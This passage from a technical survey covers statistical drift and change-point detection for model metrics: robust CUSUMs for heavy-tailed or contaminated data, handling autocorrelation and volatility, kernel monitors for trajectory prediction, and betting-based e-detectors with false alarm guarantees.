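readings per window, where α is the permitted false alarm probability. At α = 5%, no window is long enough until about reading 900. That's two and a half years of daily benchmark scores, but it may be only minutes of traffic for a metric recorded on every request.

### The false alarm guarantee

The probability of any false alarm, over an unlimited monitoring period, is at most α. The proof limits the false-alarm probability of each comparison at reading t to 8α/(3(t³ − t)). There are at most t/2 comparisons at that reading, so the probability that any of them raises a false alarm is at most 4α/(3(t² − 1)). Summing these bounds over all t ≥ 2 gives exactly α.

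This guarantee holds for all genuine distributions within the tail limits and for all contamination up to ε, provided ε is below 9%. It is much stronger than a long average run length (ARL), since the detector never raises an alarm on most streams without drift. However, the thresholds depend on the logarithm of t, so a change late in a long stream takes somewhat longer to detect.

### Four regimes of detection delay

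The delay depends on the size of the shift δ, and there are four regimes. In the table, which leaves out constant factors, τ is the number of readings before the change.

| Regime | Size of shift | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Undetectable | Below ε^(1−1/m) or 1/√τ | No guarantee of detection |
| Usual rate | From there up to 1 | log(τ/α) / δ² |
| Tail-limited | From 1 to ε^(−1/m) | log(τ/α) / (m log δ) |
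| Contamination-limited | Above ε^(−1/m) | log(τ/α) / log(1/ε) |

Tang and colleagues also prove that no detector with the same false alarm guarantee can shorten these delays by more than a factor of about log τ.

In the second regime, halving the shift quadruples the delay, as it does for an ordinary CUSUM on normal data. Extreme values don't change this rate, because the detector has time to average many readings.

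A counting argument explains the other two delays. Suppose the last k readings all lie at least δ from the old mean. Without drift, contamination could produce each of them with probability ε, and the tail of the genuine readings could do so with probability at most δ^(−m). The detector has to wait until the larger of these two probabilities, raised to the power k, is below about α/τ, because only then is such a run too unlikely without drift. Solving for k gives the tail-limited delay when δ^(−m) is larger and the contamination-limited delay when ε is larger.

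With 10,000 earlier readings, α = 5% and 1% contamination, the argument implies that an enormous shift can be detected after about three readings. The actual algorithm needs at least 11, even for a complete failure, because its shortest permitted window at that point in the stream has 21 readings, and the median can't move to the new level until 11 of them come from after the change.

With lighter tails, which fall at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), the tail-limited delay is log(τ/α)/δ^θ. This delay falls much faster as the shift grows than it does with power-law tails. The contamination-limited delay is the same for both kinds of tail.

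### The smallest detectable shift

With 1% contamination (ε = 0.01), the formula ε^(1−1/m) gives a smallest detectable shift of about 0.03 units when the metric has four finite moments (m = 4) and 0.1 when it has two. Collecting more data doesn't lower this limit.

The proof constructs a drift that no detector can find. Before the change, every genuine reading is 0, and contamination replaces 1% of readings with the value δ/ε. After the change, the system produces this same mixture of zeros and rare large values, so its true mean is δ, and the contamination follows the same mixture. The stream therefore has the same distribution before and after the change. The mixture must respect the moment limit. With m = 2, this allows shifts up to 0.1, with rare values of 10, and with m = 4, it allows shifts up to 0.032, with rare values of 3.2. The theorem states slightly lower limits, 0.07 and 0.027,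 because it uses a simpler bound.

In the earlier example, the share of runaway replies rose from 0.1% to 1%, which moved the average length by only 0.09 standard deviations. A model that allows 1% contamination treats the extra runaway replies as contamination, so a detector with this guarantee has to ignore them. An operator who cares about such replies needs the separate monitor for the exceedance rate.

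For a daily benchmark score with a standard deviation of four points, a limit of 0.1 standard deviations is 0.4 points, and few operators would try to detect a shift that small. The limit matters more for metrics recorded on every request, where much smaller shifts could be detected from a million clean readings.

### How the detector performed in simulations

Tang and colleagues tested the detector on streams of 2,400 independent readings, with a shift after the 600th. One reading in ten was contamination from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The genuine readings followed either a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails, or a t distribution with 2.1 degrees of freedom, whose variance is only just finite. Both had a standard deviation of 4.6. The researchers calibrated the thresholds for a 20% false alarm probability and ran 2,000 streams for each size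 of shift.

| | Laplace | t distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms no more frequent than without drift | Up to 0.03 standard deviations | Up to 0.01 |
| Delay for small detectable shifts | Falls as δ^(−2.6) | Falls as δ^(−2) |
| Delay for moderate shifts | Falls as 1/δ | Falls as 1/log(4δ) |
| Delay for very large shifts | Constant | Constant |

The detector seems better at finding small shifts in the heavier-tailed data only because the shifts are measured in standard deviations. Rare extremes account for most of the t distribution's standard deviation, and the middle half of its readings spans only 1.6, compared with 4.5 for the Laplace distribution. The smallest shifts that had any effect were about 3% of that span for both distributions.

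The delays follow the predicted pattern, except that they fall somewhat more steeply than expected for small shifts in the Laplace data. The simulations are a weaker test of contamination, because the outliers were centred on zero both before and after the change and so never looked like a drift or masked one. In the worst case, 10% contamination can hide a shift of a third of a standard deviation, yet the detector found much smaller shifts in these simulations. An operator shouldn't expect the same sensitivity if a logging fault suddenly records 10% of readings as zero.

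The formal guarantee doesn't cover these runs either. The contamination was slightly above the theorem's 9% limit, and the researchers replaced the very conservative proven constants in the thresholds with smaller, calibrated ones.

The paper extends the method to several metrics. In simulations with 10 metrics, 1% contamination and a 10% false alarm probability, the detector caught at least 90% of changes with a combined size of 0.5, which is a shift of 0.16 standard deviations in every metric. The theory requires the metrics to be independent of one another, but token counts and cost are not independent.

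### A running mean with capped steps

*Online Heavy-tailed Change-point detection* (Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy, 2023) uses a different robust average. Its detector keeps a running mean for every possible start time. Each new reading moves these means towards it, in steps that shrink as readings accumulate. The reading's distance from each mean is capped when calculating the step, which clips the reading around the current estimate rather than a known baseline. The detector then compares the means before and after every possible change time, and restarts after each alarm.

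The method requires finite variance. It guarantees that, on average, false alarms make up no more than a chosen share of all alarms. This differs from a false alarm probability. On a stream that never drifts, every alarm is false, so the guarantee limits the chance of any alarm at all.

In the main experiment, each stream had 1,600 readings, and its mean changed three times. The score is the gap between the number of changes reported so far and the true number so far, summed over all readings. A detector that never raised an alarm would score 2,400, and one that caught every change after 50 readings, with no false alarms, would score 150. The comparison method, Improved-GLR, assumes tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The table gives median scores over 30 runs.

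| Data | Shift | Capped steps | Improved-GLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 274 | 64 |
| Normal | 0.5 | 694 | 356 |
| Pareto, tail index 2.01 | 1 | 296 | 19,913 |
| Pareto, tail index 2.01 | 0.5 | 868 | 1,891 |

Improved-GLR gave many false alarms on Pareto data because it flagged extreme readings as changes. The robust detector performed about as well on Pareto data as on normal data, but on normal data it was two to four times slower than Improved-GLR. It was also slow on yes-or-no data, such as whether a model solves each task. When the success rate jumped between 85% and 15%, it scored 515, compared with 23 for a method designed for such data. The experiments, like Tang and colleagues' simulations, used smaller constants than the proof requires.

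### When the variance is infinite

Both detectors so far assume a finite variance. A power-law tail with an index below 2 violates that assumption, and one analysis of log ratios of token probabilities, mentioned earlier, estimated indices as low as 1.5. For such data, the mean may be the only whole-number moment that exists. Suppose instead that

E|X − mean|^(1+e) ≤ B

for some e between 0 and 1. If e = 1, this is a limit on the variance. If e = 0.5, it allows any tail index above 1.5.

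*Catoni-Style Change Point Detection for Regret Minimization in Non-Stationary Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Genalti, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for this case built from confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives an interval for the mean after every reading, and all of its intervals contain the true mean with probability at least 1 − γ. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (Wang and Ramdas, 2022) constructs such sequences from Catoni's estimator for data with a known limit on the variance, and extends them to data with infinite variance. *Catoni-style Confidence Sequences under Infinite Variance* (2022) develops the infinite-variance case further.

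The detector starts a new confidence sequence at every reading and keeps updating the old ones. Without drift, all the intervals should contain the same mean. After a change, sequences started since then settle around the new mean, while the early intervals of older sequences still surround the old one. The detector raises an alarm when no value lies in all the intervals.

The delay follows from how quickly the intervals narrow. After n readings, their width is proportional to

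B^(1/(1+e)) · ( log(1/γ) / n )^(e/(1+e)).

With finite variance, this is the familiar 1/√n. With e = 0.5, it is only 1/n^(1/3), so halving the width takes eight times as many readings. The old and new intervals separate once each is narrower than half the shift. If there were enough readings before the change, this takes a number of readings proportional to

B^(1/e) · log(T) / δ^((1+e)/e),

where T is the length of the monitoring period.

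| e | Delay grows as | Effect of halving the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/δ² | 4 times the delay |
| 0.5 | 1/δ³ | 8 times |
| 0.25 | 1/δ⁵ | 32 times |

Genalti and colleagues leave open whether a better detector could avoid this growth, but an example from another proof in their paper suggests that none can. Suppose that B = 2.1, e = 0.5, and one reading in 1,000 is 100 while the rest are 0, so the mean is 0.1. A drift doubles the frequency of the large readings, which raises the mean to 0.2. Each reading contains very little evidence of this change, so at an ARL of one million, Lorden's formula gives a benchmark delay of about 36,000 readings, even for a CUSUM that uses the exact distributions from before and after the drift. In the corresponding example with finite variance, one reading in 100 is 10, and the benchmark delay is about 3,500. Halving the shift multiplies the first delay by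 8 and the second by 4, as in the table.

The proven bound on the detection delay is useful only for its rate, because its constant factor is about 1.3 million for e = 1 and 630 million for e = 0.5. Actual delays are far shorter, but there is little evidence about them on the heavy-tailed data the method was designed for. Genalti and colleagues measured the detector's own delay only on normal and Laplace data, in 20 trials with a shift of 1 after 400 readings. It was generally faster than a similar detector designed for finite variance. On Pareto data, they ran it only inside a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial and error which of several options gives the highest average reward. None of the tests shows how the detector compares with a simple clipped CUSUM.

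### What the operator has to know

These detectors don't need the baseline mean, but they need other information that may be just as hard to obtain.

| Detector | Required information | Allows contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | ε, m and φ | Yes, below 9% |
| Sankararaman and Narayanaswamy | Limits on the variance and the range of possible means | Not in the guarantee |
| Genalti and colleagues | e, B and the length of monitoring | Not in the guarantee |

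Genalti and colleagues write that their detector needs only the length of monitoring. However, the formula for its intervals also uses e and B, and in their conclusion they leave for future work the case where these are unknown.

A few months of daily readings can't establish the tail index, so it helps to follow Tang and colleagues' advice and assume only a finite variance when in doubt. With 1% contamination, this assumption raises the smallest detectable shift from about 0.03 to 0.1 units, although φ also has to be a valid limit for the chosen m.

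The contamination level ε is harder still, because the rare readings that would reveal it look the same as a heavy tail. If the operator enters a value that is too low, the false alarm guarantee no longer holds. Entering 5% when the true level is 1% more than doubles the smallest detectable shift, from 0.1 to 0.22 units with m = 2. Learning ε from the stream is also difficult. Some methods estimate a mean almost as accurately without knowing ε, but a detector also needs a bound on the error. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) proves that, even for normal data, a valid interval for the mean has to be exponentially wider when the contamination level is unknown. Tang and colleagues list a detector that adapts to unknown contamination as an open problem.

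The guarantees of all three detectors also assume independent readings. Positive autocorrelation makes the averages of separate windows differ by more than the thresholds allow, even when no reading is extreme.

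## Handling extreme values and autocorrelation together

If a metric is both heavy-tailed and autocorrelated, the operator needs both clipping and whitening, but they interfere with each other. Whitening subtracts a prediction based on earlier readings, so one bad reading also distorts the residuals that follow it. Whitening also concentrates the evidence of a lasting shift in the first residual after the change, which clipping is most likely to cap. The best way to combine them depends on where the extreme values come from.

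### Measurement errors and shocks

A measurement error affects only the recorded value, as when a script logs one latency in the wrong unit, whereas a shock affects the process itself, and part of its effect carries over to later readings. For example, a burst of traffic that fills a queue is a shock because requests stay slow until the queue drains.

The table shows what several treatments do to an extreme value of 10 in the earlier AR(1) stream, ignoring ordinary noise. The stream has r = 0.8, and the standard deviation is 1 for readings and 0.6 for residuals. The cap is two standard deviations, or 2 for readings and 1.2 for residuals.

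| Treatment | Measurement error | Shock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10, 8, 6.4, 5.1 |
| Whiten | 10, −8, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 0, 0 |
| Clip, then whiten | 2, −1.6, 0, 0 | 2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 |
| Whiten, then clip | 1.2, −1.2, 0, 0 | 1.2, 0, 0, 0 |

Clipping before whitening makes a shock look like drift. The shock keeps eight readings above 2 standard deviations, and clipping sets them all to 2. Whitening then produces one large residual followed by seven small positive ones, the same pattern as a lasting shift of two standard deviations.

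Suppose the operator divides the residuals by their standard deviation and runs a one-sided CUSUM tuned for a shift of one standard deviation in the readings. This detector has k = 0.17 and needs a threshold of about 11 for an ARL of 930. The next table shows the highest total that each extreme value produces when the CUSUM starts from zero.

| Treatment | Measurement error | Shock |
|---|---|---|
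| Whiten | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Clip, then whiten | 3.2 | 6.7 |
| Whiten, then clip | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Whitening alone gives a false alarm in both cases. Even an error of −10 makes it falsely signal an increase, because the next residual is +8. If clipping comes before whitening, a shock of 10 takes up 60% of the threshold, and a shock of about 70 triggers an alarm by itself. If whitening comes first, no isolated extreme value can add more than 1.8, so this order is safer.

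Measurement errors do more damage in models with more lags, because an error distorts one extra residual for each lag. With coefficients of 0.5 and 0.3, an error of 10 gives residuals of 10, −5 and −3. Clipping all three to the same size leaves a net downward push, which could contribute to a false alarm for a decrease.

The operator can prevent this by cleaning the readings. Whenever a residual exceeds the cap, the operator replaces the reading with the prediction plus the capped residual and uses that value in later predictions. But cleaning makes a shock raise the CUSUM total more. After a shock of 10 in the AR(1) stream, the predictions are too low for several readings, so five residuals in a row reach the cap and the total rises to 9.2. Waiting for one more reading helps distinguish a shock from a measurement error, since that reading will be near 8 after a shock and near 0 after an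 error.

### Fitting the model when the baseline contains extreme values

A single measurement error can greatly lower the estimate of r. In a baseline of 90 readings, an error of 10 adds 100 to a sum of squares that would otherwise be about 90. On average, it adds nothing to the sum of the products of neighbouring readings, so the estimate falls from 0.8 to about 0.37. Whitening with that value leaves residuals with a lag-1 correlation of 0.56 and a long-run variance 6.6 times their ordinary variance.

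A single erroneous reading lowers the estimate of the autocorrelation r, but a shock doesn't, because the readings after it follow the model. If r is 0.8, a shock leaves the estimate near 0.8 and makes it more precise. A run of errors raises the estimate. For example, if an outage produces five consecutive readings of 10 in a baseline of 90 otherwise independent readings, the estimate rises from 0 to about 0.67.

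Several methods limit the damage from a single error:

- **Clipped residuals:** Fit r by regressing each reading on the previous one, and cap how much each residual counts. This protects against a bad value in the reading being predicted, but not in the reading used to predict it.
- **Clipped residuals and predictors:** Also cap the previous reading when calculating its influence on the fit.
- **Signs:** Record +1 when two neighbouring readings are on the same side of the median and −1 otherwise. If q is the average, the estimate for normal data is r = sin(πq/2).

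The table gives approximate estimates for the baseline with one error of 10, ignoring ordinary sampling error.

| Method | Estimate of r (true value 0.8) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.37 |
| Clipped residuals | 0.66 |
| Clipped residuals and predictors | 0.77 |
| Signs | 0.76 at worst |

The sign method is simple but imprecise. When r is near zero, it needs about 2.5 times as many readings as the ordinary estimate to reach the same precision.

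### Why a clipped stream needs its own long-run variance

An operator who clips the readings without whitening them has to raise the threshold to allow for autocorrelation. The long-run variance of the raw readings gives the wrong threshold, because clipping changes both the variance and the autocorrelation.

Suppose 1% of readings in the AR(1) stream contain measurement errors of +10 or −10. The errors double the variance but are independent of one another, so they weaken the autocorrelation. The long-run variance of the raw stream is 5 times its ordinary variance. Clipping at 2 removes most of this effect and raises the ratio to about 8.5. If the operator still sets the threshold for a ratio of 5 after clipping, Siegmund's approximation gives an ARL of about 190 instead of 930.

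Dürre and Fried (2019), in *Robust change point tests by bounded transformations*, avoid this error. They standardise the readings with the median and the median absolute deviation, clip them, and estimate the long-run variance from the clipped values. Because clipped values are bounded, the method needs no limit on how heavy the tails of the raw readings are, but it does require the dependence between readings to fade quickly enough as they get further apart in time.

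Their estimator can still give too low a value when autocorrelation is strong. They recommend a bandwidth of 0.9 times the cube root of the number of readings. At r = 0.8, where the true ratio is about 9, this bandwidth would give a ratio of 4.4 with 90 readings and 6.9 with 1,000, even if the autocovariances were known exactly.

### Volatility clustering

Readings can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other through their spread. This is called volatility clustering. A standard example is the ARCH model,

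x_t = s_t·e_t, where s_t² = 0.5 + 0.5·x_(t−1)²,

and the e_t are independent normal values with variance 1. An extreme reading doesn't indicate whether the next one will be high or low, so the autocorrelation is zero. But after a reading of 4, the next has a standard deviation of 2.9 and a 17% chance of being at least as far from the mean.

Neither whitening nor a long-run variance correction helps, because there is no autocorrelation to correct. Suppose a metric has a standard deviation of 0.5 80% of the time and 2 during long busy spells, so its overall variance is 1. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 almost never gives a false alarm in calm periods, but it gives one about every 27 readings in busy spells. The overall average is one in about 140 readings, compared with one in 930 for independent normal data. The alarms come in bunches, so the formula that converts an ARL into a false alarm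 probability no longer works. Clipping at 2 lengthens the gap between alarms in busy spells to only about 90 readings.

One remedy is to divide each reading by a recent estimate of the spread. This hides any drift that only widens the spread, and a large shift in the mean can also go undetected because it inflates the estimate. Another remedy is to model the calm and busy states separately. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, did this for software that predicts the movements of nearby road users. They found that its errors alternate between a low and a high mode, and gave each mode its own CUSUM total and threshold.

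In simulations where the modes followed a Markov chain, the average detection delay fell from 18.7 to 11.2 steps, and the time between false alarms rose from about 1,200 to 2,200 steps. When the mode never changed, the delay fell only from 12.3 to 11.8 steps. The method assigns each error to a mode by size alone, so a drift that makes the high mode more common could go unnoticed because every error would still look normal for its mode.

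### Practical combinations

The table compares three ways to handle both problems in the AR(1) stream with r = 0.8. The average delay is for a shift of one standard deviation at an ARL of about 930, with normal noise. The last column gives the delay when the system fails completely and every reading becomes extreme.

| Method | Main assumption | Average delay | Complete failure |
|---|---|---|---|
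| Whiten with a robust fit, then clip | The model is correct and stable | 55 | 6 |
| Medians of batches of 20 | The effects of a shock last for less than half a batch | 70 | 11–30 |
| Ranks, threshold from block resampling | The baseline contains many long blocks | 55 | 20–30 |

Among clipped detectors, one that whitens before clipping detects complete failure fastest, because it needs the lowest threshold. It is still much slower than an unclipped detector, which could raise an alarm after one reading. This delay is hard to avoid, because the first residual after a lasting shift looks the same as a shock.

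For normal readings, the batch median is only 64% as efficient as the mean when the readings are independent, but about 90% as efficient in long batches when they are autocorrelated at r = 0.8. However, a shock of 15 then keeps ten readings above 2, which is half of a batch of 20 and enough to move its median sharply.

Block resampling works only if the blocks are long and numerous. Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, checked this on records of 120 normal readings with r = 0.5. The change-point test compared the averages before and after each possible change time, and set its threshold by shuffling blocks of readings, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. The last column gives results for a shift of 0.85 standard deviations halfway through the record.

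| Block length | False alarms | Shifts detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 95% |
| 5 | 10% | 70% |
| 10 | 7% | 56% |
| 15 | 5.5% | 41% |
| 20 | 4.5% | 22% |

With blocks of 20, there are only six blocks to rearrange. The test was retrospective, so the shuffled records included the shift, which raised the threshold and reduced the test's power. An online monitor that resamples only its baseline avoids this loss.

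### Monitors for trajectory prediction

Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, tested a detector designed for both problems. It monitors the errors of trajectory predictors for self-driving cars, using road data from the United States, Singapore and Beijing. They model the errors with a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved mode changes over time and determines the distribution of each error. The detector works as follows:

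1. Pair each error with the one before it, so that the data include the dependence between neighbours.
2. Divide the errors into blocks of 50, and measure the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the pairs in each block and those in the baseline.
3. Subtract 0.05 from this distance and add the result to a CUSUM total.

MMD compares pairs with a similarity function, or kernel, that never exceeds 1. One extreme error appears in at most two of the 49 pairs in a block, so it can change the distance by at most 0.06.

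The table shows average delays for three error distributions. The other detectors are CUSUMs that model normal behaviour with one Gaussian, a mixture of Gaussians, or a separate distribution for each mode.

| Detector | Normal | Laplace | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel method | 17.5 | 20.5 (+17%) | 20.7 (+18%) |
| CUSUM, separate modes | 26.9 | 32.0 (+19%) | 34.4 (+28%) |
| CUSUM, mixture | 36.2 | 43.4 (+20%) | 47.0 (+30%) |
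| CUSUM, one normal distribution | 41.4 | 57.1 (+38%) | 62.9 (+52%) |

Heavy tails slowed the single-normal CUSUM the most. The kernel method was slightly more robust than the other two with Laplace errors and had a larger advantage with Student's t errors, but most of its lead was already present with normal errors. The changes were also large, since the researchers altered the recorded paths enough to raise the average prediction error by about 150%.

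The false alarm rate in this comparison is unclear because Guo and Su report a mean time to false alarm of about 2 without a unit. It can't be two steps, because the kernel method can't raise an alarm before its first block of 50 ends. Their 2025 paper reported the base-10 logarithm of this time, and on that scale 2 would mean 100 steps. But another comparison in the 2026 paper uses a value of about 1, which would mean 10 steps, again less than a block. The worst-case delay of 17.5 steps is also impossible if alarms can come only every 50 steps. Sliding windows could explain the short delays, and the 2026 paper mentions them when discussing computing time, but its algorithm and guarantees use separate blocks.

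The comparison with a value of about 1 assumed that the distribution after the change was unknown. A robust CUSUM designed for a minimum shift of 2 took 16.4 steps to detect the change, compared with 16.7 for the kernel method and 25.8 for the single-normal CUSUM. Guo and Su write that the robust CUSUM performs this well only when its assumed shift is correct, but this experiment tested only one assumed shift.

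Earlier work supports a weaker version of that claim. Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, showed that the robust CUSUM approaches optimality as false alarms become rarer, provided the true shift is at least as large as the assumed one. In their example with a true shift of 2.5, it worked with an assumed shift of 1 but failed with 5 or 10. The assumed shift therefore doesn't have to be exact, but it can't be much larger than the true one.

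### Where guarantees are lacking

Kernel methods come closest to an online guarantee that covers both problems. *Data-Driven Quickest Change Detection in (Hidden) Markov Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) proved a lower bound on the ARL and showed that the delay grows no faster than the logarithm of the ARL. Guo and Su's 2026 trajectory study adapts this method, but its settings weaken the guarantee. The false alarm bound requires the running total of distances, after a fixed amount is subtracted from each, to fall on average when there is no drift. They subtract 0.05, which equals the average distance without drift, so the total has no tendency to fall. The delay bound is also useful only for changes that move the distance by more than about 0.25.

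*Change Detection of Markov Kernels with Unknown Pre and Post Change Kernel* (2022) derives bounds for a similar detector under Doeblin's condition. Roughly, this requires the stream to have some minimum chance of returning to ordinary values within a fixed number of steps, whatever its current value. An AR(1) stream with normal noise doesn't meet this condition, because a large enough shock can take arbitrarily long to fade. A metric with a hard limit, such as latency capped by a timeout, is more likely to meet it.

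Other online methods compare the share of readings below each level before and after a possible change, so the size of an extreme value doesn't matter. *Nonparametric sequential change-point detection for multivariate time series* (2020) uses a bootstrap that allows for dependence to set thresholds for a fixed monitoring period. *Multi-purpose open-end monitoring procedures for multivariate observations* (Holmes, Kojadinovic and Verhoijsen, 2022) extends the approach to monitoring with no fixed end. Both rely on asymptotic theory, which doesn't guarantee a limit on the false alarm rate for a baseline of, say, 90 readings.

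Recent work with stronger results covers only part of the problem. Tang and colleagues' online method allows heavy tails and contamination but requires independent readings. *High-Dimensional Change Point Analysis for Temporally Dependent Data* allows autocorrelation, but it is retrospective and requires tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Dürre and Fried allow both heavy tails and autocorrelation, but their test is also retrospective. Song lists a related open problem, which is how quickly a detector can find a late change if it learns its kernel from dependent data and must limit the chance of ever giving a false alarm.

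None of these results provides a threshold with a proven false alarm rate when the stream is autocorrelated, some readings are arbitrarily wrong, and the baseline is short, so the operator still has to calibrate the threshold on streams without drift.

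## Detectors that guarantee false alarm rates without a distributional model

Detectors based on betting don't require a model of the drift-free stream or a long record of it, one of which an operator would otherwise need to calibrate a threshold. The operator states a property that the metric has before any drift, for example that the model passes at least 80% of test items on average. A short proof then gives a threshold that limits the false alarm rate for every stream with that property. But the property has to hold at every reading, whatever the earlier readings were, and autocorrelated metrics often violate this condition.

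### Betting against "no change"

Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on each reading just before it arrives. Each dollar staked on reading i pays back L_i dollars. The gambler can choose any bet that never pays a negative amount and that, as long as nothing has changed, satisfies

E[ L_i | earlier readings ] ≤ 1.

The gambler stakes everything each time, so the wealth after t readings is L_1 · L_2 · … · L_t. Without drift, no strategy can make this wealth grow on average. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that, in this case, a gambler who starts with one dollar has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c dollars. Turning one dollar into 100 is therefore strong evidence against "no change".

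*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys this approach. An e-value is a payoff that averages at most 1, and an e-process is a running wealth that averages at most 1 no matter when the gambler stops. If the operator knows the distributions before and after the change, the likelihood ratio is the bet that makes wealth grow fastest, so a sum of log-likelihood ratios in an ordinary CUSUM is the logarithm of a gambler's wealth. Betting also works when the operator can't specify a likelihood, as with scores that could have any distribution between 0 and 1.

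Suppose a model normally passes 80% of test items, and the operator wants to detect a fall to 70%. Let x be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A suitable payoff is

L = 1 + 0.625(0.8 − x).

A failure multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5 and a pass multiplies it by 0.875. At 80% accuracy, the average payoff is 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1, so the bet is fair. At any higher accuracy, the gambler loses on average.

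A single gambler makes a poor monitor. At 80% accuracy, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth falls by 0.026 per item on average, so a typical gambler has about $0.000003 left after 500 items. If the drift begins then, detection is delayed while the gambler wins back those losses.

### E-detectors

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, solve this problem by giving the gambler a new dollar before every reading. They define an e-detector as a non-negative running statistic M that, without a change, satisfies

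E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every rule τ that decides when to stop from the data so far. Two versions have simple recursions, both starting from M_0 = 0:

- **e-Shiryaev–Roberts (e-SR):** M_t = L_t · (M_(t−1) + 1)
- **e-CUSUM:** M_t = L_t · max(M_(t−1), 1)

The e-SR statistic is the combined wealth from all the dollars so far, and the e-CUSUM statistic is the wealth from the most successful one. The operator raises an alarm when the chosen statistic, M, reaches 1/a. The ARL is at least 1/a, by much the same argument as for the adaptive CUSUM. Without drift, each dollar is worth at most one dollar on average at the time T of the alarm. The gambler has received T dollars by then, so E[M_T] ≤ E[T] for e-SR, and also for e-CUSUM, which is never larger. Since M_T is at least 1/a, so is E[T]. If there is a positive chance that no alarm ever comes, the ARL is infinite.

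For the adaptive CUSUM, the argument required independent readings from a known distribution. Here it needs only the condition on the payoffs.

E-detectors also limit early false alarms, which a long ARL alone does not do. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that with a threshold of 1/a, the chance of a false alarm in the first t readings is at most t·a. With hourly readings, a threshold of 14,400 guarantees at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in 30 days. The exponential formula for independent data gave almost the same figure, an ARL of 14,000. The paper also proves a converse, that any detector that limits false alarms in this way, even when the data determine how long monitoring lasts, is equivalent to an e-detector with a threshold.

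A limit on the chance of ever giving a false alarm is stricter still, and Song warns against inferring one from an ARL. Shin and colleagues obtain this limit by giving the gambler shrinking amounts that total at most one dollar. Later bets therefore start with less money, so the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

### The pass/fail example

The table shows both statistics for five items in the example with a baseline of 80%.

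| Item | Payoff | e-SR | e-CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Pass | 0.875 | 2.19 | 1.31 |
| Fail | 1.5 | 4.78 | 1.97 |
| Fail | 1.5 | 8.67 | 2.95 |
| Pass | 0.875 | 8.46 | 2.58 |

After a fall to 70%, the logarithm of each dollar's value grows by

0.7 log 0.875 + 0.3 log 1.5 = 0.028 per item.

For an ARL of at least 1,000 items, the threshold is 1,000. A dollar staked when the drift begins needs about 245 items to reach it (log(1,000)/0.028), or up to 260 allowing for the last jump past the threshold. The e-SR detector's average delay is no longer than this, because it also counts the winnings from all the other dollars. At 100 items a day, this ceiling is less than three days. Under a diffusion approximation, which treats the logarithm of the wealth as a continuous random walk, the average delay is a little over 100 items, or about one day.

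At the same threshold, e-SR is never slower than e-CUSUM. If the model fails completely, for example, e-SR raises an alarm within 15 items and e-CUSUM within 18. The e-SR guarantee is also fairly tight. If the items are independent and the true accuracy is exactly 80%, the ARL is between 1,000 and about 1,500 for e-SR and in the tens of thousands for e-CUSUM. An operator who knows the baseline distribution exactly can lower the e-CUSUM threshold to compensate. Otherwise, Shin and colleagues recommend e-SR.

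Betting on the wrong size of drift delays detection. If accuracy falls only to 75%, the bet designed for 70% grows by just 0.0012 per item, and a dollar needs about 5,700 items to reach 1,000. The operator can divide each new dollar between several bets, because an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector. An equal split between bets designed for 70% and 75% needs only about 1,030 items if accuracy falls to 75%, and 270 instead of 245 if it falls to 70%. The operator can also use earlier results to choose the next bet. Taking the highest of several e-detectors, instead of their average, would generally invalidate the guarantee.

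Shin and colleagues simulated a change in pass rate from 50% to 60%, with a target ARL of 500. Their e-detectors spread their weight over possible new rates from 51% to 99%. The e-SR detector used the threshold that guarantees the target ARL, and they tuned the other methods by simulation. The worst average delay was 91 items for a CUSUM given the new rate and 124 for a generalised likelihood ratio detector. The two e-detectors fell between these. The logarithmic formula predicts 309 for the CUSUM.

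They also monitored the results of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team over eight seasons. The baseline was an average points difference of −1 or worse, and the only other assumption was that no game would end with a difference of more than 80. They set the threshold at 1,000, which guarantees an average of at least 1,000 games, or more than 12 seasons, before a false alarm. e-SR signalled an improvement in March 2015, during the season in which LeBron James returned to the team. The e-CUSUM detector did so in February 2016.

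### Which kinds of dependence the guarantee survives

The payoff condition concerns the mean given the past. In the pass/fail example, the chance of passing the next item can vary, but it must be at least 80% whatever the earlier results were. For scores between 0 and 1, the spread can also depend on the past, so volatility clustering doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

Positive autocorrelation invalidates the false alarm guarantee. Suppose the overall pass rate stays at 80%, but consecutive results have a correlation of 0.5 and each result depends only on the one before.

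| Previous item | Chance of failure | Average payoff per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | 60% | $1.25 |
| Pass | 10% | $0.94 |

The gambler now gains 25% on average after every failure, even though nothing has changed. A diffusion approximation gives an ARL of roughly 200 items instead of the guaranteed 1,000. Lowering the baseline would restore the guarantee only if it dropped to 40%, the chance of a pass after a failure. A detector with that baseline couldn't detect a fall in the pass rate from 80% to 70%.

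The earlier benchmark with new questions every Monday has the same problem. Drawing new questions independently for every run would avoid it. Negative autocorrelation also violates the condition, because a failure becomes more likely after a pass, but it makes long streaks of failures rarer.

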